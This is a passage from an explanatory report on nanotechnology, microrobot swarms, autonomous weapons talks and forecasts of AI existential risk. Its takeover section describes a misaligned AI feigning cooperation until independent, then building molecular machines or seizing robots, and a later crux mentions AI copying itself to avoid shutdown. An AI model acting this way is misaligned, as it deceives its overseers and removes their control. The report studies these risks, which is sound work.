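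One critic found even 1% far too high and put the chance of arrival by 2040 without transformative AI below 1 in 10,000, because very few researchers would have to make several breakthroughs in a row with no profit or arms race to drive them. The critic added that few scientists publish refutations of Drexler because a chemist who decides the idea won't work gains nothing by writing a paper about it and moves on. This makes the lack of refutations weaker evidence for the idea, but not evidence against it.

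The critic's figure seems closer to the truth for 2040, since the technology would have to go from isolated demonstrations to a working industry in under 20 years. But it is of little use for estimating the chance by 2076. Another estimate from the same appraisal may be more useful to forecasters. The researcher gave a 70% chance that the technology's effects would be very dramatic, for better or worse, if it arrived within 20 years and before transformative AI. The chance of arrival is low, but effects that large support keeping a few people on the subject, and the researcher recommended that two or three work on it at least half-time. Over the preceding five years, researchers concerned with humanity's long-term future had together devoted less than half of one person's time to it.

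### Nanotechnology in arguments about AI takeover

A misaligned AI that turned on people today would soon lose its electricity and its supply of chips, because people run the power stations and factories. It would have a reason to cooperate until it no longer needed people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI takeover, has argued that a superintelligent system might gain this independence suddenly by designing molecular machines that build whatever it needs. It could then act before people noticed any dangerous robots or factories.

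Yudkowsky offers this method as a minimum, without claiming to know that an AI would choose it. If a human can think of it after reading *Nanosystems*, he argues, something much more intelligent could presumably find a plan at least as good. His supporters add that bacteria already build copies of themselves from simple materials, and that machines with stronger chemical bonds than those in proteins should be able to outperform bacteria.

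Critics on internet forums have attacked the speed more than the final result. Published experiments come from many laboratories with different equipment and leave out details that matter at the scale of atoms. However intelligent an AI is, it can't tell which of several possibilities is true if the existing data fit all of them. It would have to do experiments, build intermediate tools and learn from failures, and people might notice the work. Simulation would help only partly, because accurate calculations for large groups of atoms take an enormous amount of computing.

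AI's recent successes in mathematics don't refute this objection, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing a new chemical reaction requires a laboratory experiment. An AI might still run thousands of automated experiments at once and choose them far better than people do, which could shorten the work from decades to years. The critics' argument makes it much less likely that an AI could build the machines within days of deciding to.

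A different reply is that AI takeover doesn't require nanotechnology. An AI could wait until people had filled factories, power stations and armies with robots, and then take control of them. So even if nanoassembly is impossible, that isn't a reason to dismiss the whole risk from AI, as some sceptics have done. But which route is possible affects what people can do about the risk. Robots would take years to spread and everyone would see them, so governments would have time to make rules. If an AI could build its own industry from molecules in a few weeks, the only safe time to act would be before anyone had created the AI.

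## Microrobotics: whether swarms of tiny robots could kill on a global scale

Microrobots need no new chemistry, since engineers already build them with tools from the chip and electronics industries. Armies already use larger flying robots as weapons. The fear is that someone could make microrobots cheaply enough, and in large enough numbers, to hunt down most of humanity.

The debate about deadly swarms covers swimming robots smaller than a grain of salt, flying robots the size of insects, and small drones. The drones are too big to count as microrobots, but nearly all the arguments are about them.

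### Swimmers, insect-sized flyers and small drones

The smallest programmable robots come from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine about 0.2 by 0.3 millimetres across, with solar cells, a processor, a temperature sensor and electrodes. It runs on about 100 nanowatts and has roughly 500 bits of memory, enough for about 60 letters. It moves by passing a current through the liquid around it. The current makes charged particles drift, and they drag the liquid along, carrying the robot at 3 to 5 micrometres a second, or 26 to 43 centimetres a day.

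The team sends programs to the robots as flashes of light, and the robots then run without help. One program made a robot look for warmth. The robot compared each temperature reading with the one before, moved in an arc if the water had become colder, and turned on the spot if it had become warmer. The robots could cost less than a cent each. But they work only in liquid and stop when the light goes out, so they would have no power inside a human body and would be close to useless as weapons.

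Insect-sized robots can fly, but not for long or by themselves. In *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing*, Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026) flew a 1.29-gram robot that was the first of its kind to rely only on its own sensors and computer. In 30 seconds it travelled 1.2 metres, avoided some plants and landed on a sunflower. A person chose the route with a joystick, and the robot needed an outside power supply. Its sensors measure its movement and height, and can't recognise a person.

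The longest flight in the papers on these machines was by a 750-milligram robot that hovered for 1,000 seconds, also with outside power and control. Kim, Hsiao and colleagues report in *Acrobatics at the insect-scale* that most flying robots lighter than a gram last less than 10 seconds.

Small drones are far more capable. Hsiao and colleagues name an 18-gram quadcopter as the smallest that does all its own sensing and computing in flight. According to the World Economic Forum (2022), a drone then had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry the extra equipment needed to find and attack people without help, although special-purpose chips might shrink that to a few centimetres.

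| | Swimming robot | Insect-sized flyer | Small drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.2 × 0.3 mm | 1.29 g | 18 g and up |
| Power | 100 nanowatts, from light | About 2 watts, from outside | Battery |
| Endurance | As long as the light is on | 30 seconds in the 2026 test | About 10 minutes for cheap models |
| Sensing | Temperature | Its own movement and height | Cameras |
| Computing | About 500 bits of memory | A small chip that keeps it stable | Enough to navigate; more in larger models |
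| Cost | Under $0.01 | Laboratory prototype | From about $30 |

### Why small machines are weak

If engineers shrank a drone to a tenth of its size in every dimension, its battery would hold about a thousandth of the energy. Its power needs would fall by less than that, so it couldn't fly for as long. One reason is that small wings meet more air resistance for the lift they produce. Electric motors also become very inefficient in robots lighter than a gram, according to a summary of *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle*. Builders use artificial muscles instead, which need high voltages. Kim and colleagues ran theirs at up to 1,925 volts.

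The 1.29-gram robot uses 2.04 watts to hover and 0.12 watts for its electronics, or about 1,700 watts per kilogram. An ordinary camera drone needs roughly 150. Its wings can lift about 2.4 grams, and its designers wanted lift of at least 1.3 times its weight so that they could control it. It could therefore weigh up to about 1.85 grams, which leaves 0.55 grams for a battery. A good lithium battery stores about 720 joules per gram, so the robot could fly for:

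0.55 g × 720 J/g ÷ 2.16 W ≈ 180 seconds

Even three minutes is optimistic, because a heavier robot needs more power, and the circuits that raise the voltage would use up some of the extra weight it can carry. Sunlight would not provide enough power either. A solar panel measuring 4 centimetres on each side receives about 1.6 watts in full sun and might turn 0.4 watts of that into electricity.

For the smallest swimmers, the main obstacle is the thickness of the water. The Reynolds number compares a moving object's momentum with the drag of the fluid:

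Re = ρvL/μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, v the object's speed, L its length and μ the fluid's viscosity. The number is about a million for a human swimmer and about 0.001 for the Pennsylvania robot. At 0.001, momentum has almost no effect, so the robot stops as soon as it stops pushing.

Radios and cameras also work poorly when they are very small. An antenna works best when it is at least a quarter as long as the radio waves it handles, which for Wi-Fi means about 3 centimetres. A robot 0.3 millimetres long would need waves so short that water absorbs them within a millimetre, which is one reason the Pennsylvania robots receive light signals and reply by changing how they move. At a distance of 10 metres, a lens 0.1 millimetres wide blurs together points less than about 7 centimetres apart, however good the camera behind it is, and that is too coarse to distinguish one face from another.

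Small moving parts also wear out quickly. The plastic hinge in a robot's wing can survive about 300,000 large bends, or 15 minutes of flight at 330 wingbeats a second. The protein in an insect's hinge survives 300 million, enough for more than ten days of continuous flight at that rate. Kim and colleagues redesigned the robot's wing so that the hinge bent under far less stress, and found no damage after 25 minutes of flight.

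Insects show that none of this is impossible. Locusts can cross an ocean with help from the wind, partly because fat stores about 50 times as much energy per gram as a lithium battery. Robots that burn fuel might one day fly similarly far. We can't rule out that by 2076 someone will build an insect-sized machine that flies for hours and recognises people, but nobody has yet built one that does either under its own power.

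### Weapons that need no crew

Massacres have always needed many people to carry them out. Someone has to recruit, feed and persuade them, and some may refuse. Remotely piloted drones keep part of this limit because each needs an operator's attention. Russell (2022), a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, argues in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that software that chooses its own targets would remove the limit, letting one person launch a million weapons as easily as ten. He calls the result "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

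These weapons would appeal to a government deterred by nuclear weapons because they could target victims by age, sex or ethnic group and leave buildings intact. Another attraction is that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, whereas the first nuclear explosion in a war would be unmistakable.

Much of the technology exists. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish drones the size of a dinner plate had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without human direction. Companies already fly more than 3,000 small drones together in displays, although a central computer controls them. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin mentions an attack by 31 homemade drones on a Russian base in Syria. The drones cost about $200 each and did millions of dollars of damage.

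In 2017 Russell showed diplomats *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones kill politicians and students. The Russian ambassador replied that such weapons would not be possible for another 25 or 30 years. The defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote an article telling people not to fear them, and critics of the film suggested that simple nets would stop such drones. Russell and several colleagues answered that countries have reasons to build large drone armies and that defending a whole population is difficult.

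Nets and jammers would protect an army base far better than a city, where millions of people go outdoors every day. The argument that swarms could kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon is therefore fairly strong. Its main gap is that nobody has shown a very large swarm can find its targets without central control while someone is trying to stop it.

### From mass killing to extinction

Hardly anyone has studied whether such weapons could end humanity. Turchin observes that most of the writing on them is about law and morality. The few exceptions include Turchin's own article, some forum essays, and a book chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke that covers both swarms and the use of AI with nuclear weapons. Nothing on the subject is as detailed as Freitas's calculations about replicators. The rough arithmetic below can show which assumptions matter but can't give a reliable probability.

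Turchin thinks drone swarms could threaten humanity as a whole only if four conditions held:

- Artificial general intelligence arrives well after cheap, capable robots.
- Drones cost less than a dollar each.
- Defences lag behind.
- Great powers build swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians.

The first condition has become harder to meet since Turchin wrote, because AI has advanced faster than small robots. The condition matters because a superintelligent AI would pose larger dangers of its own and might also give defenders better tools.

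Turchin then estimates the cost. If each machine killed one person, killing 10 billion people would take 10 billion machines, which would cost $300 billion at $30 each, the price of the cheapest drones on sale in 2018. Turchin assumes that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion, so the price would have to fall to $10 per machine. These figures assume that every machine succeeds. If nine out of ten failed, the cost at 2018 prices would be $3 trillion, about as much as the world's governments spend on their armed forces in a year.

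The drones' short range is a bigger difficulty. A cheap drone can travel 1 or 2 kilometres. With a range of 2 kilometres, it can reach targets within an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. The land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres, so an attacker would need more than 10 million launch points to reach all of it. Far fewer would be enough to reach most people, who live on a small part of the land, but to cause extinction the attacker would have to kill everyone else too. Turchin answers that larger vehicles could carry the drones and that small engines might give them a range of 1,000 kilometres. But eight billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 800,000 tonnes, and other countries would probably notice someone building and moving that many.

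Even successful attacks would leave survivors. Suppose that each wave of machines kills a fraction p of the people it can reach, and that a fraction s of humanity is permanently out of reach. After k waves, the number of survivors from a population N is:

N × [s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ᵏ]

The table uses 8 billion people and waves that each kill 90% of those within reach.

| Waves | Survivors if machines can reach everyone | Survivors if 1 person in 1,000 is out of reach |
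|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 million | 807 million |
| 3 | 8 million | 16 million |
| 7 | 800 | 8 million |

Even if the machines could reach everyone, it would take seven waves to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the forecasters' definition of extinction. If some people were out of reach, no number of waves would be enough unless those people made up less than one in 1.6 million of the population. The formula also overestimates how many people later waves would kill, because the survivors of one wave would be better hidden or defended than those who died.

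Turchin doubts that shelters would save many people. Most people could stay in a basement for only a few days, bunkers need air from outside, and only a few thousand people, such as the crews of nuclear submarines, would be very well protected. That number is close to the threshold for extinction. But people on remote islands might also escape, as Turchin acknowledges, and so might those who live far from any launch point.

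How long people would have to hide depends on how long the machines keep working. Drones left outside get wet, lose propellers and run out of battery. If half of the remaining machines broke down every month, 8 billion would fall to about 2 million after a year and to almost none within three years. Attackers could send replacements only while their factories, mines and power stations kept running, and these would soon stop if the people who operate them were dying too.

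Defenders would also learn. Turchin lists lasers, guns, jammers, nets and other drones as possible countermeasures, finds a weakness in each, and expects attack to stay cheaper than defence. That may be true on the first day, but over several months defenders could combine these methods, copy whatever worked elsewhere and attack the factories making the drones.

Turchin concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to be an existential risk and puts the chance that they cause extinction at about 1%, without deriving the figure from a model or saying what period it covers. Even 1% looks high for machines that can't replace themselves. Turchin also notes that biological weapons might cost thousands of times less, so a group that wanted to kill everyone would have little reason to choose robots.

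### Police swarms and wider wars

Swarms are attractive as weapons because they can choose their victims, but this also makes them an odd means of causing extinction. A government that pays for machines that can tell people apart presumably wants some of those people to live. Such a government might commit genocide, permanently destroying a people, but humanity would survive.

Lock-in is easier to imagine, because a loyal swarm could replace soldiers and police who might defect. Turchin suggests that a power trying to unite the world by force would need weapons that could reach everywhere and also act as police, and that only robots could do both. The swarm would still need maintenance, new machines, and software that nobody could turn against its owner. This is a way of seizing power through AI, and the AI directing the machines would matter more than their size. Small size would help a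 regime mainly by making the machines harder to see or avoid.

Swarms could also add to the risk indirectly by making other wars more likely. The forum essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* argues that autonomous weapons may lower the threshold for starting a conflict and make it more likely to escalate, possibly to nuclear war. Turchin suggests that swarms might undermine nuclear deterrence, as weapons from nanofactories could, or that someone might use them to attack anonymously and let another country take the blame. A wider war might then combine nuclear weapons, disease and drones, each killing people the others had missed. Turchin considers this much more likely than extinction by swarm alone.

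### Machines that copy themselves

Microrobots that could build their own replacements from materials around them would not depend on the attacker's factories, and could outlast people's stores of food. Their numbers could grow exponentially, subject to the same energy and material limits as nanoreplicators.

No microrobot is close to being able to copy itself. The Pennsylvania robots contain circuits made in a commercial chip factory, which uses very pure materials and some of the most complex machinery in the world. To copy itself, such a robot would have to do the work of that factory, then add the copy's electrodes and cut it free.

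Living cells are a more promising material because they already copy themselves. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) put clusters of frog embryo cells in a dish of loose cells. The clusters swam around and pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Over several days the piles became new clusters that looked and moved like the first ones and could gather cells in turn. The researchers had not altered the cells' genes.

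The process soon died out when the parents were simple balls. The team then used AI to find a better shape, one like an open mouth that swept up cells more effectively. Parents of this shape produced four generations of descendants, according to the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*.

The experiment shows that a group of cells can reproduce by assembling parts, which biologists had previously seen only in molecules. It is not evidence that a robot can live and multiply in the wild, because the researchers supplied the most complicated component, living cells, and the clusters only pushed them together. A robot that assembled copies of itself from finished motors and computers would be doing something similar. The clusters had no electronics, could not hunt, and could not reproduce without fresh cells.

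If someone made a small machine that could live on natural materials, it would probably use either nanoassembly or engineered biology. A forecaster should count most of the danger under that heading, to avoid counting it twice. A third possibility is a fully automated industry, in which large robots run the mines and factories that make small ones. The industry as a whole would replicate even though no single machine did. Whoever controlled it, whether an AI or a ruler, would already have most of the power needed to dominate humanity.

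### The Geneva talks of 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that in September 2026 the two countries' opposition was already casting doubt on the outcome of the talks.

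A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with members promising further discussions to develop new rules within two years. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, writes that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that the conference gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

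Support for a treaty has grown. Russell counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in 2022. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots now counts 130 countries that support a binding agreement of some kind. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a binding agreement could allow some autonomous weapons. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects humans can't predict or control.

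Russell describes a narrower compromise that a group of supporters and opponents of a ban discussed in 2019. It would set a minimum size for autonomous weapons, which would rule out swarms of small machines for killing people but allow submarines, tanks and aircraft. The precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell would prefer a complete ban, because a size limit would still allow machines to decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

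As a safeguard against attacks that kill millions, a limit on weapon size would be harder to undo quickly than a rule that a person must approve each attack. The approval rule would mean that such attacks again needed many willing people, but a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Inspectors can measure a weapon's size, and a country that had built only large machines could not quickly turn them into billions of small ones.

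If the Geneva talks fail, supporters could take a treaty to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. The assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty this way in 1996, after another body that worked by consensus failed to agree on it. Thirty years later, that treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

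## Putting dates and probabilities on the risks

After tracing how a technology could lead to a catastrophe, forecasters estimate how likely the catastrophe is and when it might happen. They have no past cases to count, because no technology has yet wiped out humanity or made a tyranny permanent. Instead, they use base rates, trend lines, chains of premises, expert panels and forecasting tournaments.

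### Base rates, trend lines and chains of premises

A base rate is how often something has happened before. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives natural pandemics as an example. Historical records suggest that a very deadly one has about a 25% chance of occurring in any century. For the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the chance is:

1 − 0.75⁰·⁷⁷ ≈ 20%

Modern medicine is a good reason to lower this figure. In 2022, experts put the chance at 8%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, put it at 4%.

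Base rates can also put an upper bound on the risk of something that has never happened. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The natural risk is therefore probably far below 1% a century. One weakness of this reasoning is that only survivors can do the calculation. It also doesn't apply to technologies that nobody had during those centuries.

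To estimate the risk from a new technology, a forecaster has to use a base rate from something similar, and the estimate depends on what counts as similar. AI might be compared with electricity and the internet, or with the arrival of humans on new continents, which was followed by the extinction of many large animals. The method is not much help if two reasonable comparisons give estimates hundreds of times apart.

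Trend lines are more useful for dates. The fall in the cost of mapping a neuron, from about $16,500 in 1986 to about $100 in recent projects, is a halving roughly every 5.3 years. For a government willing to pay $10 billion for a map of a human brain, the present cost of $8.6 trillion would have to fall by a factor of 860:

log₂(860) ≈ 9.7 halvings

9.7 × 5.3 years ≈ 51 years

On this trend, somebody could afford the map at about the end of the fifty-year window. But the trend is based on only two data points, and the cheaper method Schons describes, at $1.40 per neuron, would achieve more than thirty years of progress at once. If new results keep falling on the same side of the trend line, the trend is failing. Emulation also requires knowing how neurons learn, and nobody has a trend line for that discovery.

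A chain of premises, such as Carlsmith's for AI takeover, can show which step people disagree about, but it leaves out any route its author did not think of. If the overall probability changes a lot when the forecaster uses more or fewer steps, it depends more on how the forecaster divided the problem than on the evidence.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to connect such chains to events that people can check. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 linked questions about AI risk. Each answer in such a tree changes the probabilities further along, so forecasters can update the tree as events happen.

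### How panels and tournaments work

A panel combines the judgements of many experts. Averaging cancels out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share, and the members may be unusually worried about the danger, as they probably were in the Oxford survey of 2008. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds and different examples of low probabilities. These estimates differ by a factor of 750,000, so they can hardly be treated as measurements of the risk.

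Forecasting tournaments reward people for accurate forecasts, which works well for next year's elections but badly for human extinction. Nobody could receive a reward for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) gives two other reasons: forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right, and it is hard to find earlier events that could stand in for the long-run outcome.

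Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will say, is a partial solution because organisers can score the predictions straight away. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some people to this method and others to ordinary scoring based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. But the researchers could test this only on questions whose answers they could find out. If everyone makes the same mistake about the year 2100, forecasters who predict that mistake will still score well.

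### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to combine these methods ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general. They worked on 59 questions, many of which covered several dates.

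*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could change their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and revised again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

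The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring. They also rewarded good written explanations, which gave participants a financial reason to persuade one another.

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The experts' AI and nuclear figures come from specialists in those subjects, and their figures for all causes come from all the experts.

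| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leads to extinction | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, nearly twice the chance they gave AI, but thought nuclear weapons were only a fifth as likely as AI to kill everyone. Their figures imply that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

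The forecasts for 2050 were much lower than those for 2100. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report median estimates of 0.03% from superforecasters and 1.1% from experts for the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2050. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives about 0.2% for superforecasters and 2% for experts by 2076.

### Why few people changed their minds

After months of discussion, the two groups were still about as far apart as before. They disagreed partly about when AGI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine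 times, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

One participant, Peter McCluskey, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He also found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

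Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

The choice of participants mattered too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Their median therefore reflects the views of people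 who study existential risk and is weak evidence of what most AI researchers would answer.

The top fifth of superforecasters on reciprocal scoring put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%, both well below their groups' medians. These estimates don't clearly deserve more trust than the medians. Only five experts were in that top fifth, and superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their scores may reflect familiarity with their colleagues' views more than skill at predicting the future.

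Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Someone can think a danger is unlikely and still think too few people are working on it.

### The check on 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, counting a question asked about several dates as a separate question for each date.

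Both groups underestimated AI progress. They had forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this forecast and three on AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

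Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

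Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

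The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. A rule that assumes no change would do well on such questions until a catastrophe happened.

People who did well on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about 2100 than those who did badly, so the accuracy results do not settle the debate about long-term risk. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are a reason to trust them more about its speed, but not necessarily about whether AI will kill everyone.

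More of the forecasting questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Twenty-two opponents debate AI

The tournament's organisers wondered whether people would agree if they concentrated on one subject and had more time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023 for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

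The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public, they said, had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

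Misunderstanding was probably not the cause, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers then looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change people's minds. They illustrate how informative a good crux was with a participant who starts at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower that person's estimate to 6.2%, and its failure to happen would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

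0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The worried group and the sceptics gave different headline numbers but similar answers to some other questions. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would be better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making most people miserable.

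The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups had, in effect, chosen different base rates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to animals that met a more intelligent species.

The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity very small or very poor for at least a million years. A permanent world tyranny with billions of subjects would not have counted, so both groups' estimates exclude the risk of lock-in.

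### The expert panel of 2026

In 2025, the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts include many prominent computer scientists and economists, so it is a better guide to wider expert opinion than the tournament was.

In the spring of 2026 the panel gave dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

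The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It would be easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The overall chances are lower:

by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%

by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

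The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance and had a slightly earlier median date, 2047.

Even these forecasts may be too slow. The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

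The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
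|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction a quarter of the probability they gave catastrophe. Applying that ratio here would give a rough extinction risk of 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. The ratio and the estimates come from different groups of people, so the results are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

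The estimates also seem to depend heavily on which experts are asked. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe this large by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. Four years and several generations of AI later, the broader panel gave only 10%, even assuming rapid progress.

Assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert also gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Such changes might make lock-in more likely, but the survey did not ask whether they would be permanent, and countries have recovered from authoritarian rule many times.

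A forecaster needs the probability of rapid progress to combine the 2% and the 10% into one figure. The panel's experts instead estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. Their average answer was 23%, which the panel's first report, in 2025, presented as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. Readers later noticed the discrepancy.

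The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, this person expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, 15%. The expected share is:

0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 15% = 28%

This person would answer 28% while believing 20%. Some participants may also have misread the question and given their own probability, so nobody can work out the panel's true view from the answers. The institute wrote the question but described it wrongly in its report, which it later corrected. Anyone using a survey result should therefore read the original question first.

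### How well people have predicted technology

Forecasts for 2076 look fifty years ahead, and very few forecasts that long have been precise enough to score. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge the list. The judges found about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field.

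Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found a similar difference in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They scored predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The predictions were fairly accurate overall, and more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects.

Steady improvement in computer chips probably explains much of the difference, because it gave forecasters a trend to follow. Nanoassembly and microrobotics depend on materials, chemistry and energy, and have no comparable trend, so forecasters should use wider ranges of dates for them than for AI.

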